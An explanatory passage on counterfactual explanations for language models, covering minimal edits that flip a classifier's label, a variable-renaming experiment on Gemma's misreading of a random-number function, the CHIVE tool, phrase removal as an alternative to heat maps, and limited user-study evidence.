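A *counterfactual explanation* shows a change to the input that would have changed the output. For text, *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as changing a text as little as possible so that the model puts it in a different class. If a model labels "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi." negative but "Friendly staff, superb gnocchi." positive, replacing "bland" with "superb" was enough to change the decision. A heat map gives only a score for "bland" and doesn't show what another word in its place would do.

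The same idea works for models that write free text. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and the range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

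The names "max" and "min" may have caused the mistake, since they suggest the limits of a range. To test this, the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does. Gemma then made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. In further tests, the names "upper" and "lower" also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

A heat map might also have coloured "max" and "min", but it wouldn't have shown whether their meaning, their order or the arithmetic around them caused the problem. The edit distinguished these possibilities because it changed only the names. It is also direct evidence about the model's behaviour, since it doesn't depend on an attribution method, but it doesn't show how the names affected the model's internal calculation.

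Choosing informative edits takes work. CHIVE, software developed by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a language model to propose 5 to 15 edits for each unexpected behaviour and collects new responses to each edited prompt. With Claude Opus as the investigator, this costs about $1 to $2 per behaviour. Comparing a single response before an edit with a single response after it would be unreliable, because a model's output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In their tests, the researchers count an edit as effective if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less.

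Even an effective edit can be misleading if it changes several things at once, because nobody can tell which one mattered. Some behaviour is also unstable. The main character in a generated story might be "Sarah" with one wording of the prompt and "Anna" with another, for no apparent reason. The researchers filtered out such cases. They also don't treat their software's written conclusions as the truth, because these may miss other causes.

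### Removing phrases instead of scoring them

Tools can also use grammatical units to alter texts. Instead of giving each phrase a score, a tool can remove the phrase and show the new output beside the shortened text. In the review "The staff were friendly, but the gnocchi was not good," removing everything after the comma leaves a natural sentence about the staff, whereas removing only "good" leaves "the gnocchi was not", and the odd wording may itself affect the model's output. Removing whole phrases can therefore reduce the problem of strange inputs, provided that the parser finds good phrase boundaries.

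If a tool showed users the model's output after a phrase was removed, there would be no colour scale to misread. Removing "not" would also show how the model handled the negation, which a single score for "not good" would hide. But a long text has too many combinations of phrases to show them all, and a tool that showed only single removals would miss repeated information, because removing one copy may not change the output.

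### Do altered texts help people?

There is little evidence from users. In the study by Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, people rated altered texts for trustworthiness and coherence but did not use them to predict a model's behavior or make a decision. In the main experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, language models made the predictions. An altered text can accurately show the effect of one edit and still leave a person unsure what the model would do with the next input.

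An earlier experiment by Arora and colleagues gives some reason for caution. When participants had practised editing hotel reviews without highlights, their later edits changed few of the model's labels, perhaps because they had no good way to choose which words to change.

A counterfactual explanation might avoid that difficulty because it shows a change to the text that is known to affect the model's output. For the classifier that reacts to any mention of gnocchi, replacing "gnocchi" with "risotto" would expose the fault. Replacing "bland" with "superb" might also change the label, and a user who saw only that edit would get a sensible but incomplete account of the classifier. To avoid misleading users, a display would therefore need to show more than one edit, including some that made no difference.
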